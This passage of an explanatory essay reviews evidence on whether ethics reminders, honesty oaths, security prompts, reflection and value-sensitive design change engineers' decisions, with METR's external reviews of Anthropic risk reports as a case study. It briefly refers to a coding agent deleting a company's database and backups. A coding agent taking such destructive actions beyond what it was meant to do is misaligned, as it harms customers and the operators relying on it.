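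METR was harsher about the section on whether AI could automate research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR also wrote a second version that left out one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct them. In the post accompanying the reviews, it recommends reading the original.

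None of these reviews changed a release date, because they came too late to do so. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, three months before METR's formal review began, and Opus 4.6 was also public before METR had finished. We therefore can't tell from the lack of a delay whether the reviewers could have persuaded Anthropic to wait.

### Questioning only the worried people

In the most troubling episode in these reviews, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees on whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Three said this was likely within three months, given better tools, and two said it was already possible. After contacting those five to clarify their answers, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

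METR objected that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It later saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think the pressure had been strong. Anthropic said the five had either judged a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

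Even gentle follow-up questions can bias the result if only the worried people get them. Anthropic followed up only with the five worried employees, so their number could fall but not rise. Some of the eleven who gave reassuring answers may also have misread the threshold, and some might have changed their minds if asked. A red team can avoid this bias by questioning a sample of people on both sides, or by asking everyone the same follow-up in writing.

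This also complicates the idea that structured reflection improves safety judgment. After being asked to reconsider, at least four of the five employees were less concerned. They may have been right, but a lab that treats changed minds as a sign of good questioning would have counted them as a success even if they were wrong.

### Who can question a lab, and when

Reviewers depend on the company for information and sometimes for permission to publish. In the pilot, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR reports only one change, which was to reword a minor point about Opus 4.6's training so that it revealed less. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only confidential material.

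It is harder for outsiders to see how OpenAI and Google DeepMind challenge their own safety arguments. METR used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, so an outsider has at least questioned some of OpenAI's assumptions. In a 2026 pilot, METR also assessed the risks from several companies' internal use of AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies had no right to approve the publication and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Neither case has a record like Anthropic's, which lets readers follow an objection from the first draft to the final text.

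Anthropic's rules already called for internal challenge before the 2025 pilot. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader explains that an earlier version of the company's policy on catastrophic risks required feedback from internal teams on each report about capabilities or safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, similarly requires the company to seek internal feedback on each Risk Report, looking for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the feedback with the report and decide whether the assessment is good enough. They then pass the report, the feedback and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to share the final report,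 unredacted, with at least 200 employees, which gives someone with sincere doubts a chance to raise them without having been assigned to.

External review is mandatory in fewer cases. Anthropic must arrange one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. A model counts as highly capable only if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar". Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic says it won't restrict what reviewers publish except to protect confidential information, which would rule out the veto it held that spring.

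Anthropic's mandatory external reviewers still receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw would therefore be asking executives to reverse a decision. Anthropic says it will try to work toward having these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

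## Do reminders of moral principles change what people do?

Reminders of moral principles cost far less than an outside reviewer, and a lab can show them to every engineer before every decision. The deployment team's release form could open with "Remember our commitment to building AI responsibly." This is a general reminder, one that appeals to ethics without naming a risk or an action. The hope that such reminders work comes mostly from research on cheating.

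### Why a reminder might work

In 2008 the psychologists Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed a theory of self-concept maintenance, which holds that people want to profit but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can excuse. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* with an experiment in which people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The average report was 3.63. It would have been about 3.5 if everyone had been honest, and 6 if everyone had reported the highest number. If the theory is right, reminding people of their standards just before they are tempted should make small lies harder to excuse.

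In 2004, Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick described a different problem, which they called ethical fading. People stop noticing the moral side of a decision and come to see it as purely a business or technical matter. The deployment team might discuss Thursday's release only in terms of speed and staffing, and not think about the customers whose data the agent could delete.

An engineer who writes "backups checked" without checking them may know this is slightly dishonest but excuse it because everyone is busy, which would fit self-concept maintenance. With ethical fading, the engineer wouldn't think about honesty at all. A reminder could help in either case, by making the excuse harder to accept or by prompting the engineer to consider whether the entry is honest.

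### The Ten Commandments experiment

Mazar and colleagues tested their theory on 229 people. Some wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to exactly 10, knowing that two people chosen at random would get $10 for each grid they solved. Half of the participants tore out their worksheet and kept it, so nobody could check the score they reported.

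Among people who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed an average of 4.22 solved grids, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. People who couldn't cheat solved about 3.1, whichever list they had written. The reminder therefore seemed to eliminate cheating. The result became famous, and researchers cited it in policy recommendations to President Obama.

Verschuere and colleagues coordinated 25 labs that repeated the experiment using a protocol the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 19 labs and 4,674 people. Among those who could cheat, people who listed commandments claimed 0.11 *more* grids than people who listed books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so even the largest reduction it included was tiny compared with the original reduction of 1.45. The result barely varied between labs, and the reminder worked no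 better in labs with more religious participants.

The replication's weakness is that there was hardly any cheating to reduce. Among people who listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, compared with 1.16 more in the original study. The replication therefore takes away the best-known evidence for moral reminders, but it can't rule out that they help people who are strongly tempted. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, the original authors suggested that smaller testing groups or wider public knowledge of dishonesty research might explain the difference. Verschuere thought the original result might have been due to chance.

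### Signing at the top

A second well-known idea was to have people sign a declaration of truthfulness before filling in a form rather than after. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that signing first made people more honest. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 161 people in total, and a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. An AI lab could copy the idea by moving the engineer's sign-off to the start of the release form.

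Signing first doesn't seem to reduce cheating. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), written by the five original researchers and two others, reports six new studies with 5,794 people. Signing first made no difference in any of them, including one that repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. Cheating was common enough for an effective reminder to reduce it, with between 23% and 56% of people cheating in the comparison groups of the studies that measured it individually.

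Kristal and colleagues also found that, before the insurance experiment began, customers in the sign-at-the-bottom group had driven about 75,000 miles on average, compared with about 60,000 in the other group. Random assignment of so many people would almost never produce such a gap. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, reported evidence of fraud in the mileage data. The journal retracted the paper that September. Mazar notes the retraction on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*, part of a project in which researchers account for their joint work with Gino. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later alleged that someone had also tampered with data from the first laboratory experiment. Gino has denied falsifying data.

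### Promising to do something specific

In most of these signing studies, every participant signed somewhere, so the studies couldn't show whether making a promise is better than making none. The evidence on that question is more encouraging. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), 21,506 people in the UK and US earned money in a sorting task and then reported their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Some made no promise, and the rest committed to one of 21 honesty oaths.

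Without an oath, 31.3% of people underreported their income. The most effective oath cut this to 18.5%. People who took it promised specifically to be honest when reporting what they had earned from the sorting task. Ten of the 21 oaths raised the share of income people declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

An oath that began "I am an honest person" had no credible effect, which is some evidence against the theory of self-concept maintenance. If people cheat only as far as their self-image allows, that oath should have been ideal. Oaths that spelled out the act or stated that misreporting was forbidden did better, perhaps because they left less room for excuses. But this comparison is only suggestive, because no oath did significantly better than a plain promise to "provide honest information" once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

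The release form's equivalent of the best oath would be "I have opened the permission file, and these credentials cannot delete the backups." An engineer who hasn't opened the file would have to write something plainly false. By contrast, "I am committed to safety" is true of nearly everyone on the team, including the person about to hand over the broad credentials.

Two details of the experiment would help someone designing the form. People who took an oath just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it on average, compared with 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task. The researchers who had helped choose the oaths predicted their relative success hardly better than chance, which is a reason to test a prompt before requiring it across a company.

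Honesty oaths can also increase dishonesty. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small benefit across several studies but the opposite effect in one of them.

A bigger problem for AI labs is that many safety shortcuts don't feel selfish. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested business students with two kinds of lie. Without an oath, 33% told a lie that benefited them at another person's expense, and 79% told a lie that benefited both people. An oath reduced the selfish lies by 70% but the mutually beneficial ones by only 14%, which was not statistically significant, although students who had taken the oath felt worse about telling them. An engineer who signs off on the credentials without reading them helps the whole team unless something goes wrong, so this shortcut looks much more like a mutually beneficial lie than a selfish one.

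### A code of ethics for software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects what developers say they would do. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals to imagine they had just become lead developer at a fictional company.

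The researchers told about half the participants that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short vignettes, each describing a dilemma, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers based most of the vignettes on questions that developers had posted online.

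One vignette offered a choice between staying late at the office and copying work data to a personal hard drive to continue at home. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have copied the data, compared with 6 of the 56 who didn't. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. The researchers also tracked whether students had looked at the code, and leaving out two who had barely done so didn't change the result.

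The experiment was too small to show that the code has no effect. By the standard calculation, splitting 105 people into two groups gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. Correcting for 11 questions lowers that chance. With the most effective honesty oath, the share of people who underreported fell by 13 points, and this experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size on any one vignette. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't, and even that gap wasn't significant. It may well have been chance, since the students' answers to the same question hardly differed between those who saw the code and those who didn't.

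The experiment has other limits. The comparison group had also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code works better than a one-line reminder, not whether it works better than no reminder. Participants saw the code once, in a questionnaire, and only said what they would do. The researchers also favored dilemmas that people had disagreed on in a pilot, and a code that tells developers to avoid harm may not settle those.

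The result is consistent with mixed findings in other professions. McNamara and colleagues adapted their method from a 1998 experiment with business students, which also found no significant effect. But they cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present.

One of the study's vignettes described software that cheats on tests, modeled on Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal when the researchers later asked whether any vignette had reminded them of the news. None of those 19 had been willing to build the cheating software, while some of the other students had. Students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway. Still, the result suggests that the deployment team might learn more from a page about a company that lost its database and backups to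 a coding agent than from a page of principles.

Later work on AI ethics has tried to make the principles more engaging. *Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners* (Pant, Hoda and McIntosh, 2024) cites the ACM result but doesn't repeat the experiment. The researchers gave 29 employees of an Australian IT company a short talk and a 13-question quiz about hypothetical dilemmas. The employees rated their own awareness and understanding of AI ethics higher after the quiz than before. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't look at any decisions the employees made in their own work.

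### Does it help to think for longer?

People may not need reminders of principles they already hold if they only lack time to apply them. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Brian Gunia and colleagues, which Trang (2011) describes for the Kellogg School of Management. Participants could tell another person the truth or lie in the hope of earning more. Some had to choose immediately, and some had to think for three minutes first. Others exchanged one email with a stranger who faced the same choice and planned to act either honestly or selfishly.

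Of the people who thought for three minutes or heard from an honest stranger, 84% told the truth, compared with 53% of those who chose immediately or heard from a selfish stranger. When asked to explain their choices, truth-tellers described the situation as a moral one and liars described it as a matter of self-interest, as one would expect from ethical fading. If the result is right, a pause helps, but talking to a colleague who only wants to meet a deadline doesn't.

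Other studies have not found the same benefit from time. In *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) asked some of their 1,389 participants to answer within 5 seconds and made others wait at least 30. The people in a hurry were more honest. In the clearest comparison, 65.5% of them told the truth, against 56.8% of those who waited. Thirty seconds is much shorter than three minutes, but Andersen, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Allowing for Reflection Time does not Change Behavior*, gave people an extra day and found no change in cheating. *Does Honesty Require Time?* reports a repeat of a related 2012 experiment, in which time pressure had increased cheating among 72 people. The repeat, with 428 people, found no such increase.

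Differences in who gets hurt may explain some of the disagreement. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* pooled experiments that pushed people to rely on intuition. This led more people to lie when the harm fell on abstract others, an increase equivalent to going from 40% of people lying to about 49%. There was no significant effect when the harm fell on a concrete person. The future users of an AI model are highly abstract potential victims, so time to think might do more good at a lab than it did in games between two players. This inference extrapolates from small lies about money to decisions about risk.

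*Risk-taking for others* (2022) is closer to the deployment team's problem. Participants chose between two gambles, one of which was better for them but riskier for somebody else. People who first discussed the consequences with peers chose the safer gamble more often than people who had to think about them alone. This result favors a meeting over a mandatory pause, although the experiment was a game with no deadline or product at stake.

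### Asking "What could I do?"

A prompt can also change the question people think about. In *Does "Could" Lead to Good?*, Zhang, Gino and Margolis (2018) studied moral insight, their term for finding a solution that honors both of the conflicting moral demands in a dilemma. According to Ethical Systems' summary, *Trying to solve an ethical dilemma?*, people made better ethical decisions when encouraged to think about what they *could* do rather than what they *should* do, because this led them to consider more possibilities.

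If the deployment team asks "Should we let the agent deploy on its own?", it frames the decision as a choice between its promise to the director and the safety of customers' data. If it asks "What could we do?" instead, someone might suggest releasing on Thursday with credentials that can't delete anything, so the team would keep its promise and lose very little. Asking what the team could do therefore suits many engineering decisions better than a reminder to be honest.

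This evidence needs caution, however, because Gino co-wrote the paper. Ethical Systems now notes in its summary that several of Gino's publications have been retracted or are under review. The four studies in Data Colada's original complaint came from other papers, and Many Co-Authors has a page for recording who collected the data for each study in this one. Even if Gino handled none of the data, showing that the effect is real would take a replication by researchers with no connection to the original team. A lab that likes the question could run a small test itself by asking half its teams what they "should" do and half what they "could" do, then having someone who doesn't know which teams got which wording compare their plans.

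## Do prompts about a specific risk change the code and models engineers produce?

The developers who read the ACM's code of ethics only said what they would do. Other researchers have had developers write code or train a model, prompted some of them about one specific risk, and scored what they produced. The deployment team could make a similar comparison between the permission files of engineers who saw the question "Can these credentials delete the backups?" and those of engineers who didn't.

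### Forty students and a password

Much of this research is about storing passwords. If a website stores passwords in plain text, exactly as users typed them, anyone who steals the database can read them all. Developers are therefore supposed to hash each password, which means running it through a function that is practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief can still hash millions of common passwords and look for matches. Developers therefore add a salt, a random string that differs for every user, so that the thief has to start over for each user. A deliberately slow hash function such as bcrypt also makes each guess take longer. With free libraries, developers can do all of this in a few lines of code.

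In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) asked 40 computer science students to write registration code for a social network. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. Of the 20 prompted students, 14 attempted a secure solution and 12 handed in code with at least some protection. Only 2 of the 20 unprompted students attempted a secure solution, and both gave up and handed in insecure code.

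For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) interviewed the first 20 students after they had finished the task. Nine of the ten who got no prompt had at least a basic understanding of hashing, and some could explain in detail how to hash and salt a password, but none of them had done it. Eight said that the task didn't require it or that they hadn't known it was required. Most of the unprompted students knew about hashing but had failed to notice, or to take seriously, the problem it solves.

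Students know that nobody will use their code, and many said they would have been more careful for a real employer. To check this, in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) hired 43 freelancers to finish a photo-sharing site, posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They excluded one freelancer who suspected a study. Of the rest, 13 of the 21 who got the prompt protected the passwords in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who didn't. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew it was research. The results hardly changed, with 15 of 22 prompted freelancers writing secure code, compared with 5 of 21 unprompted ones.

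These counts are generous because the 2019 study treated any hashing as secure. The researchers also scored each submission from 0 to 7, with points for things like a random salt and a slow hash function, and a score of 6 met the industry standard. Of the 13 prompted freelancers with "secure" first submissions, five scored 6. Another five scored only 1 because they used MD5, an outdated function so fast that attackers can quickly test many password guesses. Four more prompted freelancers used Base64 instead of hashing. Base64 rewrites text in a different set of characters and anyone can reverse it, but one freelancer who chose it called it "very tough to decrypt".

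The prompt made many more developers try to protect the passwords, but it didn't give them the knowledge to do so. The deployment team could have the same problem with the prompt "Make sure the agent's credentials are safe." An engineer might respond by encrypting the file that holds the credentials, which wouldn't stop the agent from using them to delete the database.

### What changed when developers had AI assistants

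In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelancers a similar task and randomly assigned 20 to each of four sets of instructions. The first set mentioned neither AI nor security. The second added "Please use an AI Tool of your choice," the third added "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely," and the fourth added both sentences. Everyone was free to use AI. If someone's first submission stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely.

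| Instructions | Mean first score (out of 7) | People asked again | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.3 | 15 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Be secure | 4.0 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 | 3.9 |

The means leave out one person from each of the first two groups whose code didn't work. The paper's table of means and individual results show that 4.6 and 3.9 are final scores, although its text describes them as first scores.

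The security instruction clearly worked. Both groups that received it initially scored significantly higher than both groups that didn't, although the difference between "both" and "neither" only just reached significance. At the first attempt, 16 of the 20 people given only the security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 19 people with working code who were given no instruction.

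Telling people to use AI didn't help by itself. That group had the lowest average, though the gap between 0.3 and 1.3 could be due to chance. Developers who weren't thinking about security mostly asked their assistants how to make the registration work. In Yardim and colleagues' smaller lab study of 21 students, one student asked ChatGPT about password validation and adopted every suggestion in the reply except its recommendation to use bcrypt.

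Another student in the lab study, who did have the security instruction, got a good bcrypt example from ChatGPT but had trouble importing the library. The student then asked for a version that needed no library and ended up with an unsalted hash. The instruction had led the student to look for a secure method, but the import problem was enough to make the student give up on it.

Of the 20 freelancers given both the AI instruction and the security instruction, all 13 who used AI hashed the passwords at the first attempt, compared with only one of the seven who didn't. AI use may not explain the whole difference, because the freelancers decided whether to follow the AI instruction, and those who ignored it may also have paid less attention to the security instruction.

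The second request raised the average of the group with no instructions from 1.3 to 5.2, the highest final average of the four groups. Of its 15 members who had left the passwords in plain text, nine met the industry standard once the researchers asked, so they had been able to do it all along. This group overtook the others partly because the researchers sent back only plain-text submissions, so anyone who had first used a weak hash never got a second attempt. Even so, asking after the code works seems to do about as well as asking before.

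An AI lab could use this by asking about the credentials when an engineer submits the permission file and is no longer busy getting the agent to run. But the second request went only to people whose code had been checked and found to have the fault, so it was closer to a code review than to a form question that everyone has to answer.

Yardim and colleagues also asked the 40 people who had received the security instruction whether they would have stored the passwords securely without it. Thirty-one (78%) said yes. In the two groups that didn't receive it, only 6 of the 38 people with working code (16%) hashed the passwords at the first attempt. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, those 38 are a good guide to what the 40 would have done. In the 2019 experiment, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely without being told to, but Naiakshina and colleagues found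 that 14 of them had first sent insecure code. A lab that asks its engineers whether they need a prompt about credentials should give little weight to a "no".

The freelancers did this work between February and June 2024, using the assistants available then. Newer assistants may hash passwords without being asked, and coding agents now make many such choices for the engineer. The tendency to ask only for what the task requires is probably slower to change, as Yardim and colleagues argue, because people keep their habits when their tools are updated.

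### Planning first, without a word about security

The prompts described so far told developers what to care about. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether developers would think of security by themselves if they had to plan before coding. The researchers recruited 138 developers through an online research platform and asked them to write short code, or an outline of it, to store a password. Some first had to write a specification, a description of how the code should behave, in any form. The researchers didn't tell them to consider security.

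On the same 7-point scale, developers who had to write a specification averaged 1.03, and the others averaged 0.47. The difference was statistically significant but small. Of those who wrote a specification, 56% scored 0, compared with 66% of the others. Only two people scored 6, both in the specification group. Many people in the comparison group said they had made a plan anyway, but excluding these people from the analysis barely changed the result.

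Planning added about half a point here, whereas the security instruction in the experiment by Yardim and colleagues added 2.7 points. The comparison is rough, because their freelancers spent hours on a working application and probably had more relevant experience. Still, it suggests that a pause to plan helps much less when nobody names the risk. An engineer who has to write a deployment plan before setting up an agent may carefully describe how the agent will deploy code but never mention what else its credentials allow it to do.

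Hallett and colleagues then asked the developers what threats to a stored password they had considered. A few noticed flaws in the code they had just submitted. One who had stored the password in plain text wrote that the best practice was to store a salted hash, with a different salt for each password. This developer already knew the safer method but described it only when asked, which was too late to improve the code.

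Naiakshina and colleagues piloted their first experiment with seven students. After finishing the task, the students filled in a survey that included questions about secure password storage. Some of those who had received no security prompt read the questions, then went back to their code and added the protection without being told to. The researchers discarded the pilot results, but this is the nearest thing in the password research to a reflective question changing code.

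### More accurate models that were just as biased

Bias in a machine learning model is harder to spot than a plain-text password, even for someone looking for it, and takes more skill to fix. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) studied bias in models built by about 400 machine learning engineers. About 80% were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer built a model to predict people's math test scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers had those people's real scores, so they could measure how wrong each model was and for whom.

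Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in *Biased Programmers?*, randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One group trained its models on representative data. The other three got a skewed sample, which the trial's registration describes as matching social stereotypes about who is good at math, with a selection bias against women. Of these three, one got only the data, one also got a reminder that the data might be biased, and one got the reminder plus a short, jargon-free guide to correcting such samples.

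The reminder made the models more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. In this sense, bias is how far off the predictions are on average, and variance is how widely they scatter around their own average. Leaving aside random noise in the scores themselves, the two add up to the average squared error:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and two engineers who got no reminder build models that predict 230 and 270. The average prediction is 250, so the bias is −10. Each prediction is 20 points from that average, so the variance is 400. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 100 + 400 = 500. Two engineers who got the reminder build models that predict 245 and 255. The variance falls to 25 and the mean squared error to 125, but the average prediction is still 250, so the models still underrate her by 10 points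 on average.

A different prompt might remove the bias but leave the scatter unchanged, giving predictions of 240 and 280. Their average is exactly right, but the error is 400. A lab that compared the prompts by accuracy alone would pick the reminder, even though only this prompt removed the bias.

Perhaps the reminder made engineers more careful in general, so that they tested their models more thoroughly but never corrected the skewed sample. Similarly, a warning that production differs from the test environment might lead the deployment team to write better tests but leave the credentials as they were. Researchers therefore need to score an artifact for the risk the prompt named as well as for its overall quality.

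Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, though they may have been better engineers to begin with. Most people didn't follow it, and as a group, those who received it built worse models than those who got only the reminder. This is discouraging because a plain-language guide is the obvious way to give engineers a remedy they lack. For the deployment team, a ready-made set of narrow credentials would probably help more than a page explaining how to write them.

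Cowgill and colleagues found that most of the bias came from the skewed training data. Representative data also led engineers to put in more effort, which accounted for about a third of the reduction in bias. Whoever supplies the data may therefore affect the result more than a prompt to the engineer does.

The experiment's incentives also favored the reminder. Grades and prizes depended on how accurately the models predicted scores for a representative population, so engineers stood to gain by correcting the bias. The deployment team's engineers have no such incentive to narrow the agent's credentials.

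### Warnings at the moment of choice

A prompt can also appear inside the tool, just as someone makes the risky choice. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, tested this with people who weren't machine learning experts. Participants had ten minutes to model American mortgage decisions as accurately as they could, using a web tool that automated the technical work. They ticked boxes to choose which facts about applicants the model would use, and the options included race, gender and ethnicity.

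Half of the participants saw the message "Caution: You have selected training fields that can potentially introduce bias into the model" when they ticked one of those three boxes. They could ignore it. After training a model, they also saw a chart of how it treated different groups. The other participants saw only measures of performance.

People who saw the warning and chart used an average of 1.12 of the three sensitive facts, compared with 2.35 for the others. Their models were also fairer by one measure, the equal opportunity gap. For applicants who had actually been approved, the researchers calculated the share of each group that the model would also approve. The largest difference between groups averaged about 14 percentage points without the prompts and 5 with them.

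Li and Toxtli-Hernández's experiment was small. They recruited 48 people and excluded 14 for failing attention checks or not following instructions, which left 17 in each group. They didn't test the warning and the chart separately, so either one might account for most of the effect. Participants could also probably guess from the warning what the researchers wanted, and people in studies tend to act on such guesses.

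The participants who built the fairer models rated them less morally acceptable, at 3.05 out of 7 compared with 3.60 in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance. A researcher who relied on such ratings might have concluded that the prompts did harm.

This warning seems to have reduced bias when the reminder given to the machine learning engineers mostly didn't, most likely because the warning was easier to act on. Participants could simply untick a box, whereas the engineers had to work out how their sample was skewed and apply a statistical correction. A warning about an agent's credentials would probably work best next to the delete permission, with a button to remove that permission.

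Such warnings can also work on developers. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 GitHub users, in which a programming library displayed security advice. Of the participants who received a warning and advice, 73% improved their insecure code.

However, a badly framed warning can push people toward a worse choice. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) showed business decision-makers arguments about the ethics of AI. Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led them to abandon AI in favor of human review, even when the AI reduced racial and gender disparities. Arguments that compared AI with the status quo had the opposite effect. A prompt that only lists what a coding agent might break could similarly lead the deployment team to return to human approval that catches very few problems. The prompt should also ask how often the approver finds a problem.

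### Did the engineers' judgment change, or only the task?

An obvious objection to the password experiments is that they have little to do with judgment. "Store the passwords securely" is a requirement, and developers generally try to meet requirements, so their doing so isn't evidence that the prompt improved their judgment.

The freelancers hired in 2019 had much the same view. Ten said that security should be part of the client's task description. One offered to add security for another €20. Another wrote, "If you want, I can store the encrypted password," even though his instructions had already asked for secure storage.

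The objection is largely right about the explicit instructions. Whoever writes such an instruction has already noticed the risk and judged it serious, so the developer only has to know a remedy and apply it. The results show that developers do this more often when asked, but not that they would notice a different security problem in their next project. An instruction also can't cover a risk its author never thought of.

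The objection applies less to prompts that left the decision open. The students in the pilot went back to their code after reading some questions, and the people building mortgage models could have ignored the warning. Writing a specification also helped, without any mention of security. But the students' case was an anecdote from a discarded pilot, the mortgage experiment had 34 participants, and writing a specification helped only slightly. The evidence that instructions change code and models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that reflection does.

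One experiment could separate the effect of better judgment from the effect of being told what to fix. Researchers would ask engineers to write a permission file for an agent that could delete the backups and read customers' private messages. Some engineers would get the instruction "Do not let the agent delete the backups," some would get the question "What is the worst thing this agent could do with these permissions?" and some would get neither. The instruction should prevent deletion but do little about the messages. If the question improved engineers' judgment, more of those who got it should address both risks.

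A lab may not care whether it has changed engineers' judgment about a known risk. If it already knows that agents can delete backups, it should forbid this in the release form and check the permission file, because safe permissions protect customers whatever the engineer was thinking. Open questions are worth engineers' time mainly for risks that nobody has yet added to the form.

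## Do value-sensitive design exercises and interviews change designs?

An engineer who considers the worst thing an agent could do will probably think of the database first, because engineers look after databases, and may not think of the customers whose private messages are stored in it. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others began developing in the 1990s, starts with the people a technology affects and works back to the code.

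### Three investigations and a pack of cards

A team using value-sensitive design moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out who the technology affects (including people who never use it), which of their values are at stake and where those values conflict. For the deployment team, the people affected would include the customers whose records are in the database and the support staff who would take their calls after an outage.

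In the empirical investigation, the team interviews, surveys or watches those people to find out what they think and do. The team might learn that customers mind a short outage much less than an agent reading their messages. In the technical investigation, the team examines how features of the technology help or hinder the values in question. An engineer might notice that the credentials for deploying code also give access to every message, and look for a way to separate the two permissions.

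All this takes time, so designers have turned parts of it into cards. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* that the Envisioning Cards cover four criteria: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness, meaning how widely people will use the technology. The deployment team might turn these into questions such as "Who besides our customers could this agent affect?" and "Who will look after these permissions in five years?" For values, it could ask whether customers would rather have faster fixes or more privacy. For pervasiveness, it could ask "What if every team in the company copies this setup?", which few people would think of in a premortem about Thursday's release.

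The cards are part of the conceptual investigation. A team can go through the whole pack without talking to a customer or opening the permission file, so a good discussion may leave the design unchanged.

### What gets engineers talking about values

*Finding Values Levers* (Shilton, 2013) examines how ordinary design work, rather than a scheduled card session, can get engineers talking about values. Katie Shilton, an information researcher at the University of Maryland, observed two projects while taking part in them. In one, a lab wrote mobile phone software that tracked users' locations, habits and behavior. In the other, engineers were designing a future architecture for the internet.

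Some activities within the design work helped the engineers agree that a value mattered. Shilton calls these activities values levers, "practices that open new conversations about social values" and encourage people to accept those values as design criteria. A design criterion is a requirement the product has to meet, like a minimum battery life. Engineers can agree that privacy is important without having to do anything about it, but if they agree that a location tracker should delete old data, someone has to write the code to do that.

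Shilton and Estrin describe a three-year education project in the phone-sensing lab, where engineers faced questions about privacy, consent and equity, and about which data to keep or forget. Shilton and Estrin give examples of addressing these questions by changing design practice as well as by teaching ethics. This is evidence about real engineering work, which most studies of reflection lack. But there was no similar lab without the project to compare against, so it is hard to know which changes the engineers would have made anyway.

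For the deployment team, a lever might be a recovery drill. Engineers who practice restoring the database from its backups have a practical reason to ask who else can delete those backups. Shilton thinks lab leaders and advocates can strengthen such levers. Here, they could add one question about customers' data to a drill the team already runs.

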